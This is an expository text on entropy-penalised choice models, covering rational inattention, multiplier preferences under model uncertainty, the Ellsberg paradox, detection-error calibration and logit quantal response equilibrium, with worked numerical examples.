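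For continuous options, a physical measure such as length or area is a natural candidate. Mattsson and Weibull extend their account of effort and mistakes to this case. If a careless dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, a bullseye with a tenth of the board's radius has a reference probability of 0.01, however the other regions are drawn. But the modeler still has to choose which quantity to measure. If a driver covers 60 miles at a constant speed between 30 and 60 miles per hour, a reference uniform in speed gives a probability of 1/2 to going faster than 45, while one uniform in journey time gives 1/3.

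Different observations would count against each candidate:

| Reference | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Uniform | People in a hurry favour some options, or splitting an option in the list changes the predictions for the rest |
| Past behaviour | Predicted choices become more extreme with each repetition while actual choices stay the same |
| Default or salience | Changing the default or the layout has no effect on hurried choices |
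| Physical measure | Careless choices do not spread out in proportion to length or area |

These checks require choices from more than one menu or at more than one temperature, because with only one set of choice probabilities, changing the utilities can offset any change in positive reference weights.

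## Letting the decision maker optimise the reference

A model can let the decision maker choose the reference distribution q instead of taking it from habit or a default. If A, B and C have known utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the problem is trivial. The best q puts all its probability on A, so the decision maker always picks A, incurs no penalty and gets the full utility of 2. Optimising q is interesting only when the decision maker does not know the utilities in advance.

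Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention covers this case. Option x gives utility u(x, ω), where ω is an unknown state of the world about which the decision maker has a prior belief μ(ω). Before choosing, the decision maker can learn about the state in any way they like, for example by checking one fact precisely or several facts roughly. Formally, they choose the probability of each signal in each state, and then take the option with the highest expected utility given the signal they receive.

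Learning costs τ per unit of mutual information, which is the average amount by which the signal reduces the entropy of the decision maker's belief. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost by treating learning as asking a series of yes-or-no questions that each cost the same. The total cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions, which mutual information measures.

### Why the best reference is the average choice

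Telling apart two signals that lead to the same option adds to the information penalty without changing the choice, so an optimal decision maker has only one signal per option. Each signal then amounts to a recommendation, so we can drop the signals and describe the whole strategy by p(x|ω), the probability of choosing x in state ω.

Let p̄(x) = Σ μ(ω) p(x|ω) be the average probability of choosing x across states. The mutual information between choices and states is

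I = Σ μ(ω) KL( p(·|ω) ‖ p̄ ),

the average relative entropy between choice in each state and average choice. To see what happens with some other reference q, split log(p/q) into log(p/p̄) + log(p̄/q) and average over options and states:

Σ μ(ω) KL( p(·|ω) ‖ q ) = I + KL( p̄ ‖ q ).

The last term is zero when q = p̄ and positive otherwise. Average choice p̄ is therefore the reference that minimises the expected penalty, and the minimum equals the cost of learning. So rational inattention is the original problem solved separately for each state, with the same reference in every state, which the decision maker picks before learning anything.

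Theorem 1 of Matějka and McKay's 2015 paper follows directly. For τ > 0, the optimal choice probabilities are

p(x|ω) = q(x) exp(βu(x, ω)) / Z(ω), where Z(ω) = Σ q(x) exp(βu(x, ω))

and q(x) = Σ μ(ω) p(x|ω).

The decision maker chooses as if they knew the state and followed the Gibbs formula. Their ignorance matters only through q.

### Solving for q

In each state, the best attainable value is τ log Z(ω). Substituting this into the objective leaves a smaller problem, in which the decision maker chooses q to maximise

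Σ μ(ω) τ log Z(ω).

Since Z(ω) is linear in q and the logarithm is concave, this objective is concave. Its derivative with respect to q(x) is τ times

S(x) = Σ μ(ω) exp(βu(x, ω)) / Z(ω),

which we can call the score of option x. At the optimum, all options with positive probability must have the same score, or moving probability between them would help. The average of the scores, weighted by q, is always 1, so that common score is 1. Matějka and McKay call this the normalisation condition. Multiplying it by q(x) gives back the requirement that q equal average choice.

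Any option with q(x) = 0 must have a score of at most 1, because otherwise the decision maker would gain by starting to use it. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for an optimum and use them to identify the consideration set, the options that the decision maker chooses with positive probability. An option can thus have zero probability because it isn't worth considering, rather than because a modeller ruled it out.

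### A safe action and a risky one

Matějka and McKay (2014) work through a simple case in the supplementary material to their paper. Suppose a safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 1 in the good state, which has probability g, and 0 in the bad state. Let τ = 0.5, and let q be the average probability of taking the risky action. Then Z is qe² + (1 − q)e in the good state and q + (1 − q)e in the bad one. Setting both scores to 1 gives

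q = ( g(1 + e) − 1 ) / (e − 1),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Below that range the decision maker always takes the safe action, and above it always the risky one.

| g | Average probability of risky, q | Risky in the good state | Risky in the bad state | Average if q is fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.384 |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.164 | 0.026 | 0.408 |
| 0.4 | 0.284 | 0.518 | 0.127 | 0.454 |
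| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.616 |

If g is at or below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269, the decision maker never takes the risky action. At g = 0.5, a decision maker who takes the risky action thinks the state has a 73.1% chance of being good, and one who takes the safe action thinks it has a 26.9% chance. The same two beliefs arise at g = 0.3, but with different frequencies. Learning is worthwhile only if it leads to one of these two beliefs. Their average, weighted by frequency, must equal the prior g, so g must lie between them. If g is below 0.269, the benefit of learning is too small to offset the penalty.

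The normalisation condition for the risky action also holds at q = 1 for every g, because Z is then e² in the good state and 1 in the bad one, which makes the action's score g + (1 − g) = 1. But q = 1 is not optimal at g = 0.3. The safe action's score is then g/e + (1 − g)e = 2.01, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the decision maker would gain by using it. Always taking the safe action yields 0.5, compared with 0.3 for always taking the risky one. The safe action's score falls to 1 only when g reaches e/(1 + e), or 0.731.

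At g = 0.3, the decision maker stops choosing the risky action entirely once the temperature τ reaches 0.59. With a fixed positive reference, the decision maker would still choose it with positive probability at any finite temperature.

The gain from learning can be tiny near the threshold. At g = 0.3, expected utility minus the penalty for learning is 0.5012, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. A person who never looked into the risky action would lose almost nothing, so it is hard to tell from the choices of people near the threshold whether they optimise.

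### When there is no formula

The example has a formula because it has only two actions and two states. With two actions and n states that all have different payoff gaps, clearing the fractions in the first-order condition leaves a polynomial of degree n − 1 in q. Six states give degree five, for which there is no general algebraic formula. With more actions, one must also find which have positive probability. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, mentions that one can get around this by assuming that people's unknown tastes follow the Cardell distribution, which gives closed-form choice probabilities.

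Otherwise, a computer can alternate between the two halves of Theorem 1. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, named after two information theorists who published it in 1972 for problems in communication:

1. Start with any q that gives every option positive probability.
2. Use the Gibbs formula to compute p(x|ω) in each state.
3. Replace q with the average of p(x|ω) over the prior belief, and return to step 2.

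Step 2 finds the best choice probabilities for the current reference, and step 3 finds the best reference for those probabilities, so the objective never falls. Each round multiplies q(x) by its score S(x).

Starting from q = 0.5 at g = 0.3, the first three rounds give 0.408, 0.337 and 0.284. Close to the solution of 0.067, each round removes only about 6% of the remaining error. At g = 0.25, where the solution is zero, q eventually shrinks by about 4.5% a round but never reaches zero, so checking that the excluded options' scores are at most 1 is more reliable than waiting for their probabilities to vanish. An option that starts at zero probability stays there, so a program that started at q = 1 would stop immediately at the wrong root.

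### How choices differ from those with a fixed reference

With q fixed at 1/2, the decision maker takes the risky action with probability 0.731 in the good state and 0.269 in the bad one, whatever the value of g. The average probability of taking it changes with g only because g changes how often each state occurs. When q is optimal, a lower g also makes the decision maker less likely to take the risky action within each state. At g = 0.3, keeping q = 1/2 would give a value of 0.460 after the penalty, which is worse than ignoring the state and always taking the safe action.

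Choices also respond more strongly to payoffs when q is optimised. Suppose the risky action pays 0.05 more in both states and g = 0.3. If q stayed at 0.067, the average probability of taking the action would rise only to 0.073. With an optimal q, the probability more than doubles, to 0.156, because the action is now more worth investigating.

This effect appears in Wang's estimates for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where workers decide whether to take short paid tasks. In the fitted model, the average probability of taking a task is 2.62%. It would rise to 8.90% if the penalty on learning about tasks were halved, and to 12.87% if workers knew everything about them. The wage elasticity, measured over a doubling of pay, would fall from 0.287 to 0.068 in the first case and 0.037 in the second. The model implies that many workers skip tasks because learning more about them isn't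 worth the effort, and that higher pay leads some of these workers to look. These predictions depend on the model's assumption that the penalty has the entropy form.

Matějka and McKay prove that improving an option never makes the decision maker less likely to choose it on average. This can fail when the source of information is fixed. Suppose option 1 pays −2 or 4 with equal probability, while option 2 pays 0 when option 1 pays −2, and −2 when option 1 pays 4. The decision maker sees option 2's payoff with an error of less than 1, which reveals the state, so they take option 2 half the time. If option 2 improves to pay 0 in both states, its payoff no longer reveals the state, so the decision maker always takes option 1, whose average payoff is 1.

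#### Interchangeable and duplicate options

If the options are interchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves the prior belief unchanged, the result is the plain logit rule. Relabelling an optimal q gives another optimal q. Because the objective is concave, the average of all these relabelled versions is at least as good, and that average is uniform. The choice probabilities in each state do not depend on any other feature of the prior belief, such as how often high payoffs occur.

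Exact duplicates have the same utility in every state, so their reference probabilities affect Z(ω) only through their sum. Adding a duplicate leaves the optimal sum unchanged, so a second, identical bus takes passengers from the first bus but not from the train.

Partial duplicates fall in between. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the decision maker can choose the safe action or either of two risky actions, each equally likely to pay 1 or 0. The combined probability of choosing a risky action is 0.5 if the two always pay the same, as it would be with only one of them, and 0.878 if their payoffs are independent. In the independent case, someone who knew the state would need a risky action only 75% of the time, but the decision maker can learn less by mostly comparing the two risky actions with each other. Once the correlation between their payoffs is −0.21 or lower, the decision maker never plays safe,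 even though at −0.21 there is still a 20% chance that both risky actions pay nothing.

#### Adding an option can help another

When g = 0.25, the decision maker always plays safe with the original two actions. Adding a third action that pays 1 in the bad state and −1 in the good state raises the average probability of the risky action from 0 to 0.275, and its probability in the good state to 0.954. The third action gets the remaining average probability of 0.725, so the decision maker no longer plays safe.

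The new action makes mistakes about the state more harmful, so learning becomes worthwhile. Once the decision maker has reason to believe that the state is good, the risky action is the best choice. Adding the new action can therefore make the risky action more likely to be chosen. In a random-utility model, a new option cannot raise the probability of an old one. The same is true of the Gibbs formula when the old options keep their relative reference weights.

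Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, relaxes the prediction that people never choose some options by assuming that identifying options also takes attention. The model gives every option available in the decision maker's surroundings some probability of being chosen, and shifts choices towards the most common ones. It adds only one parameter and allows for bad outcomes that nobody chose on purpose.

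### Experimental tests of the entropy cost

Dean and Neligh tested these predictions on students in New York, using four versions of their ball-counting task. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could find the right answer. Mistakes therefore reflect reluctance to make the effort more than limits on what people could see.

In the experiment on added options, 28 people saw 100 balls, of which 49 or 51 were red with equal probability. Action a always paid 50 points, where each point was a one-percentage-point chance of winning $20. Action b paid 30 or 40 points when there were 49 red balls and 52 or 55 when there were 51, depending on the treatment. The potential gain from b was too small to justify much counting. Dean and Neligh then added action c, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. The share choosing b rose from 28.3% to 55.6% when there were 51 red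 balls and hardly changed when there were 49.

This is good evidence that people adjust how much they learn. It counts against random-utility models and models in which perception has a fixed precision. But many other penalties on learning would produce the same pattern, so the evidence does not support mutual information in particular.

The other experiments are less favourable to the entropy cost. Pooled accuracy rose slowly with rewards, but this could reflect a mixture of very different people, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly slower response than the entropy cost predicts, and only 8 a significantly faster one. Some screens may have been harder than others, which could still bias the result in this direction, but Dean and Neligh expect these differences to be small because each screen had so many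 balls. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean also found that people responded less to incentives than the entropy cost predicts.

One remedy is to make the cost a power of mutual information. The exponent is 1 in the standard model and 4.2 when fitted to the data on rewards. This change lowers the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, from 379 to 55, where lower is better.

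#### Changing the prior belief

In the worked example, changing g altered how often the decision maker held each belief but not the beliefs themselves. To test this, Dean and Neligh showed 54 people either 47 or 53 red balls and paid $10 for the right answer. They told them that the chance of 47 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Someone who was 70% sure when answering "47" when the stated chance was 50% should always answer "47" without looking once the stated chance is 75%.

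Between 27% and 35% of people who should have stopped at a given chance always gave the more likely answer, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who should have kept looking. This difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have excluded an answer still gave it sometimes. These results may understate the model's success, because someone might look at an unusually easy screen even if looking is not worthwhile on average. People who should have kept looking mostly held the predicted beliefs, with one significant difference in six comparisons.

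#### States that are hard to tell apart

Theorem 1 also has the less plausible implication that two states with the same payoffs must produce the same choices, because the state enters the formula only through the utilities. In the last experiment, 23 people earned $10 for saying correctly whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range that ran from 41 to 60 at its widest. Under the entropy cost, they should make as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. But accuracy improved by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50.

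This is probably the most serious objection to the entropy cost, because neither changing τ nor raising mutual information to a power can fix it. Dean and Neligh got a much better fit with a cost, proposed by Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, that makes neighbouring states harder to distinguish. The problem should matter most when states have a natural order, as counts and distances do, and less when someone is finding out, say, which of three unrelated suppliers is unreliable.

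The objection also affects the theory's foundations. Dean describes his proof with Andrew Caplin and John Leahy that, within a broad class of costs, only the entropy cost implies both of two properties. The first is that small changes in the prior belief do not alter the beliefs people hold when they choose, and the evidence for this is mixed. The second is that only payoffs matter, which the last experiment contradicts.

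Optimising q also requires people to know how much effort attention takes them. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) varied the reward for accuracy and asked people how much they would pay to make the task easier. People offered more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own effort. Experience and feedback did not reliably correct this. People may therefore choose a poor q even if the entropy penalty describes their effort well.

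## Minimising expected utility: the formula as a worst-case belief

Convention (c) minimises E_p[u] + τKL(p‖q). Here A, B and C are states of the world, such as a good, a middling and a poor harvest. The decision maker chooses an act, such as planting a particular crop, that yields utility 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. The reference q is their best guess at the probabilities of the states, and p is another belief they might consider.

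An imagined opponent picks p to make the act look bad, but pays τ for each unit of relative entropy between p and q. Changing the sign of u in the identity that confirmed the Gibbs distribution gives

E_p[u] + τKL(p‖q) = −τ log E_q[exp(−βu)] + τKL(p‖p*),

where p*(x) = q(x) exp(−βu(x)) / E_q[exp(−βu)].

The right-hand side is smallest when p = p*, so p* is the worst-case belief and −τ log E_q[exp(−βu)] is the value of the act. At τ = 1, the weights for A, B and C are 0.027, 0.110 and 0.5. Dividing them by their sum, 0.637, gives the worst-case belief of 0.042, 0.173 and 0.784. The value is −log 0.637 = 0.450, compared with an average utility of 0.7 under q. It consists of an expected utility of 0.258 under the worst-case belief plus a penalty of 0.192.

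The decision maker compares acts by these values. The first act has a higher expected utility under q than an act that gives 0.6 in every state, but its value falls below 0.6 when τ is below about 2.9.

QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* points out that the worst-case belief changes with the act. An act that gives 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C has a worst-case belief of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179 at τ = 1, and its value is 0.973. Nobody could hold both beliefs at once, so p* is better read as a way of testing an act than as a forecast. An even mixture of the two acts gives 1 in every state, so the opponent has nothing to exploit and the mixture is worth 1. That is more than either act is worth alone, so the criterion favours hedging.

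### Multiplier preferences and the meaning of τ

Economists call this criterion multiplier preferences. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 2001, drawing on engineers' work on controls that still perform well when the model behind them is slightly wrong. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), they build economies in which households and policymakers have a best-guess model but know it is only an approximation and cannot rule out similar ones.

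Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets the temperature as the decision maker's degree of trust in q. The original act shows what happens as trust falls:

| τ | Worst-case belief in A, B, C | Value |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.175, 0.290, 0.535 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.097, 0.241, 0.662 | 0.561 |
| 1 | 0.042, 0.173, 0.784 | 0.450 |
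| 0.5 | 0.007, 0.075, 0.919 | 0.304 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.069 |

As the temperature τ rises, the value approaches expected utility under q, and as τ falls towards zero, it approaches the utility of the worst state with positive probability under q. When τ is large, the value is roughly mean utility minus the variance of utility divided by 2τ, and the approximation is exact if utility is normally distributed.

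A high temperature keeps p close to q in both readings. In the choice-rule reading, this means that the decision maker hardly responds to utility. Under multiplier preferences, it means that they treat their best guess as correct and pick the act with the highest expected utility. At a low temperature, the chooser in convention (a) almost always takes the best option, while the multiplier decision maker considers only the worst state. The idea that a lower temperature makes someone more rational therefore does not carry over to multiplier preferences. The multiplier decision maker takes the act with the highest value, so p does not describe random behaviour here.

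The criterion can be very sensitive to unlikely disasters. Suppose we add a state D with a utility of −10 and a reference probability of 0.001, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total stays 1. Expected utility under q barely changes, from 0.700 to 0.689. But at τ = 1 the worst-case belief gives D a probability of 0.97, and the criterion's value drops from 0.450 to −3.12. At τ = 10 it drops only from 0.670 to 0.651.

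### Negative inverse temperature

In the single formula that Ortega and colleagues use for conventions (a) and (c), the value is (1/β) log E_q[exp(βu)]. In the example it runs from the worst-case values at negative β to the penalised values at positive β:

| β | −∞ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.304 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 1.027 | 1.306 | 2 |

As β increases, the value rises smoothly from the lowest utility to the highest, and it equals the reference average at β = 0. The formula is easier to follow in β than in τ, because τ = 1/β jumps from minus infinity to plus infinity at β = 0, while p passes smoothly through q.

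Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, describes the two halves of this curve as the pessimistic and optimistic cases of one identity. Reversing the sign of every utility turns one problem into the other. This is why the worst-case belief for the act that gives 0, 1 and 2 is 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, the same as the choice distribution for utilities 2, 1 and 0 in convention (a). If p is a belief and β is positive, the formula describes wishful thinking, in which people accept a penalty for believing that things will go well. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed such a model in 2019.

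### Strzalecki's result

In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms for variational preferences, a broad class that replaces the opponent's penalty τKL(p‖q) with almost any convex function c(p). If c is infinite for every belief except q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If c is zero for some set of beliefs and infinite for all others, the decision maker judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that set.

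Strzalecki proved that adding Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle singles out multiplier preferences, with expected utility as the case of infinite τ. Under this principle, if two acts give the same result outside some event, their ranking does not depend on that shared result. The theorem also assumes a continuity condition and at least three non-overlapping events that the decision maker regards as possible.

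To see how another penalty can break the principle, compare a risky act that gives 1 in A and 0 in B with a steady act that gives 0.3 in both. The two acts give the same utility in C. At τ = 1 their values are:

| Penalty | Utility in C | Risky act | Steady act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.135 | 0.139 |
| Relative entropy | 1 | 0.584 | 0.590 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.595 | 0.589 |

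With the relative-entropy penalty, each act's value depends on the sum of q exp(−βu) over the states. State C adds the same amount to both sums, so it cannot change which is larger. The quadratic penalty gives the mean minus half the variance here, and the effect of C on the variance depends on the act's utilities in the other states. Raising both acts' utility in C from 0 to 1 therefore reverses the ranking.

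In the proof, the sure-thing principle and the other axioms imply that the decision maker ranks acts by E_q[φ(u)] for some increasing function φ. The preferences are also variational, so adding a constant k to every utility raises E_p[u] + c(p) by k for every p and leaves the ranking unchanged. Therefore φ(x + k) must equal a(k)φ(x) + b(k). Up to scale and an added constant, the only increasing, concave solutions are straight lines, which give expected utility, and −exp(−x/τ), which gives multiplier preferences.

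This form implies that, for bets that depend only on the unknown state, the decision maker behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with the more risk-averse utility −exp(−βu). An observer who sees only choices among such bets therefore cannot tell distrust of q from dislike of risk. To separate the two, the observer also needs to see choices involving known odds.

### The Ellsberg choices

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment provides such choices. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. Expected utility cannot explain this, because someone who is indifferent between red and black in the second urn must give each a probability of a half, which makes the two urns equally good.

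Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing 0. Strzalecki treats the draw from the first urn as a lottery with known odds, which the opponent cannot change, so a bet on it is worth 0.5. For the second urn, the best guess gives each colour a probability of 0.5, and at τ = 1 a bet on either colour is worth −log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹) = 0.380. The worst-case belief gives whichever colour is bet on a probability of 0.27. This accounts for the indifference between colours and the preference for the known urn.

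Strzalecki also proposes measuring τ by the size of this preference. An experimenter first finds the sure amount that someone considers as good as the known bet, which reveals the curvature of their utility. The corresponding amount for the unknown bet then gives the temperature. For example, if a risk-neutral person can win $100 and values the known bet at $50 and the unknown one at $45, their temperature is about $248.

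The argument depends on what counts as a state. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If the states are the three colours, these choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to the first pair. Multiplier preferences then cannot explain the choices. Multiplier preferences can explain them if the states are the possible compositions of the urn, because each bet then has known odds in each state, and only the bets on red and on "black or yellow" have the same odds in every state.

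### Doubt within and across models

When the states are urn compositions, the opponent can change the weights on them but not the odds of a draw from an urn of known composition. Hansen and Sargent make a similar point about statistical models in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023). They argue that if the states are the unknown parameters of a model, Strzalecki's axioms capture doubt about how much weight to give each parameter value, not the fear that the model itself might be wrong, which first motivated multiplier preferences. They therefore use a separate penalty for each kind of doubt and see little reason to merge them.

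Hashidate works out when the two penalties amount to one. Let τ₁ be the temperature for departures from each model and τ₂ the temperature for departures from the weights on the models. The decision maker first finds the worst-case value of an act under each model m:

v(m) = −τ₁ log E_m[exp(−u/τ₁)].

They then treat the models as states with utilities v(m) and apply the same formula at τ₂. If both temperatures are τ, exp(−v(m)/τ) equals E_m[exp(−u/τ)]. Averaging this over the models gives the expectation of exp(−u/τ) under the weighted average of the models, so the two steps reduce to a single multiplier criterion with that average model as q.

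With different temperatures, the exponential in the second step no longer undoes the logarithm in the first. In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two forecasts. One gives boom, normal and crash probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 3, a claim that pays 1 in a boom has a value of 0.255. A single temperature applied to the average forecast gives the same value only at 1.062. That temperature doesn't fit a claim that pays 1 in a normal year, which requires a temperature of 1 because the forecasts agree about normal years and τ₂ has no effect.

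More generally, the inverse of the required temperature is approximately a weighted average of 1/τ₁ and 1/τ₂. The weight on 1/τ₂ is the share of the payoff's variance that comes from disagreement between the models, which is 10% for the boom claim. An analyst who observes choices between claims with different shares could therefore estimate both temperatures, if they know which models the investor considers.

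Hashidate proves that, when more than one model has positive weight, the combined penalty is a single relative entropy if and only if τ₁ = τ₂. The corresponding result for values is slightly narrower, ruling out a single criterion whenever the share due to disagreement varies between acts, which it always does with two distinct models and at least three states. With two states the share is constant, but Hashidate shows by example that a single criterion can still fail.

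The convenient choice τ₁ = τ₂ makes the decision maker ignore any disagreement between models that leaves their average unchanged. This matters for the Ellsberg choices if the decision maker also doubts the odds in the known urn. Suppose the known urn is one model with a 0.5 chance of red, and the unknown urn is two equally weighted models with chances of 0.75 and 0.25. With τ₁ = 1, a bet on red from the known urn is worth 0.380. The same bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.354 at τ₂ = 0.5, 0.380 at τ₂ = 1 and 0.398 at τ₂ = 3. The decision maker therefore shows the usual preference for the known urn only if they trust the weights less than the models. In Strzalecki's version, the known urn is better at any finite temperature only because its odds are not in doubt.

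The reduction also depends on relative entropy. Hashidate considers the power-divergence family of penalties, which includes KL(p‖q), its reverse KL(q‖p) and the quadratic penalty. Within this family, only KL(p‖q) produces a value of the form −τ log E_q[exp(−βu)], except when there are just two states with equal reference probabilities. At high temperatures, every penalty in the family gives the same mean and variance terms, and the values first differ in the skewness term. For the original act at τ = 2, the values are 0.561 under KL(p‖q), 0.570 under the reverse and 0.548 under the quadratic penalty.

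### Calibrating the temperature

Urn experiments are one way to set τ, but macroeconomists usually set it by asking how hard it would be to tell the worst-case model from the best guess. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) use this approach in *Doubts or Variability?* to reinterpret a stock-market puzzle. Thomas Tallarini had shown that a standard model could explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets, but only with a risk-aversion coefficient of around 50 or more. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high risk aversion in people's other decisions. Barillas and colleagues show that doubt about the model of consumption growth has the same effect on prices as extra risk aversion.

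Their calibration has four steps:

1. Choose a temperature and compute the worst-case model.
2. Imagine a statistician who has as much data as is really available and uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide which of the two models generated it.
3. Calculate how often the statistician would pick the wrong model, averaging over the cases in which each model is true. This is the detection-error probability.
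4. Adjust the temperature until that probability seems reasonable.

The decision maker's fear is hard to dismiss when the probability is near 50%, because the data can hardly separate the models. If the probability is near zero, the data would already have ruled out what the decision maker fears.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* reproduces the calculation for 235 quarters of US data. If shocks to consumption are permanent, a detection-error probability of 10% corresponds to τ = 6. The worst-case model then lowers annual consumption growth from about 2.0% to 1.65%, which seems a reasonable worry. But if consumption tends to return to a fixed trend, τ = 6 gives a detection-error probability of about 40%, and τ must fall to 1.2 to bring it back to 10%. A temperature estimated with one model is therefore a poor guide to how much doubt the same number represents in another.

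Barillas and colleagues conclude that plausible detection-error probabilities bring the model close to the observed reward for holding shares. With permanent shocks, matching that reward fully requires a risk-aversion coefficient of 50, which corresponds to a detection-error probability of about 3%. Investors would then fear something they could nearly always detect from the data if it were true, so doubt probably explains much of the reward but not all of it.

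Choosing an acceptable probability remains a judgement, and data on behaviour may not settle it. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, proves that an analyst cannot identify both the decision maker's best guess and their preferences, even if the worst-case belief is fully known. In the running example, the worst-case belief (0.042, 0.173, 0.784) could come from q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at τ = 1 or from q = (0.097, 0.241, 0.662) at τ = 2. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the best guess is a model they have estimated themselves.

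The temperature matters less in some problems than in others. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, apply the criterion to statisticians who distrust their models. For squared errors in large samples, they find that the usual maximum-likelihood estimate remains optimal if the statistician places no restrictions on how the model might be wrong. With certain restrictions, the best estimate does depend on the temperature. Because researchers may find the temperature hard to specify, Andrews and colleagues also look for rules that perform reasonably well across a range of temperatures.

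Another objection is that the criterion covers too narrow a range of doubts. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes Levin and Williams, who warned in 2003 that the resulting robustness "may be somewhat illusory". Policymakers often have several quite different models to consider, while the opponent mostly chooses distributions close to a single model. Lowering τ is a poor remedy, because it puts more probability on bad states that q already includes but cannot add any that q leaves out.

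Hansen and Sargent suggest varying both temperatures and examining the resulting worst-case beliefs. This does not produce a single correct value, but the decision maker can judge these beliefs more easily than τ itself. In the example, someone who thinks the probability of C cannot exceed 0.7 should use a temperature higher than 1.

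## Applying the rule when several players choose

Unlike the imaginary opponent who picks a worst-case belief, real opponents have their own aims and make mistakes. In a game, the utility of a player's options depends on what the others do. Each player therefore needs the others' probabilities to apply the Gibbs formula, so the closed form becomes a system of equations.

Let player i choose a distribution pᵢ with reference qᵢ, and let uᵢ(x, p) be the expected utility of option x when the other players choose according to p. A logit quantal response equilibrium is a set of distributions that satisfies

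pᵢ(x) = qᵢ(x) exp(βuᵢ(x, p)) / Zᵢ(p)

for every player and option at once. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the idea with uniform references and random errors in how players see their payoffs. Most later papers write λ for β.

Explaining mistakes by the effort needed to avoid them leads to the same equations. Given what the others do, a player's Gibbs response uniquely maximises expected utility minus the penalty τKL(pᵢ‖qᵢ). A logit equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include this penalty, so no player can gain by changing only their own probabilities. This is why Mattsson and Weibull present their model as a foundation for quantal response in games.

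### A worked game

Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let r be the probability of Up and s the probability of Left. Up is worth 4s to Row and Down is worth 1 − s, so Up's advantage is 5s − 1. Left is worth 1 − r to Column and Right is worth r, so Left's advantage is 1 − 2r. In the only Nash equilibrium both advantages are zero, which gives r = 0.5 and s = 0.2.

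With uniform references, the log-odds form gives two equations:

log( r/(1 − r) ) = β(5s − 1) and log( s/(1 − s) ) = β(1 − 2r).

At β = 1 the solution is r = 0.722 and s = 0.391. When s = 0.391, Up has an advantage of 0.954 over Down, so the odds of Up against Down are exp(0.954) ≈ 2.6, which equals r/(1 − r). When r = 0.722, Left has an advantage of −0.444 over Right, so the odds of Left against Right are exp(−0.444) ≈ 0.64, which equals s/(1 − s).

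| β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| 20 | 0.534 | 0.201 |
| infinite | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The probability of Up is the same at the two extremes and higher everywhere between them, peaking at about 0.732 near β = 1.4. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, give an exact solution useful for testing a program: r = 5/7 and s = 2/7 when β = (7/3) log(5/2), or about 2.14.

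#### Why Row's own payoff matters

In the Nash equilibrium, Row's probabilities must make Column indifferent between Left and Right, so they depend only on Column's payoffs. Changing Row's payoff of 4 to 1 or 9 changes the probability of Left to 0.5 or 0.1, respectively, but leaves the probability of Up at 0.5. This is hard to believe of real people, who would surely be drawn to a larger payoff.

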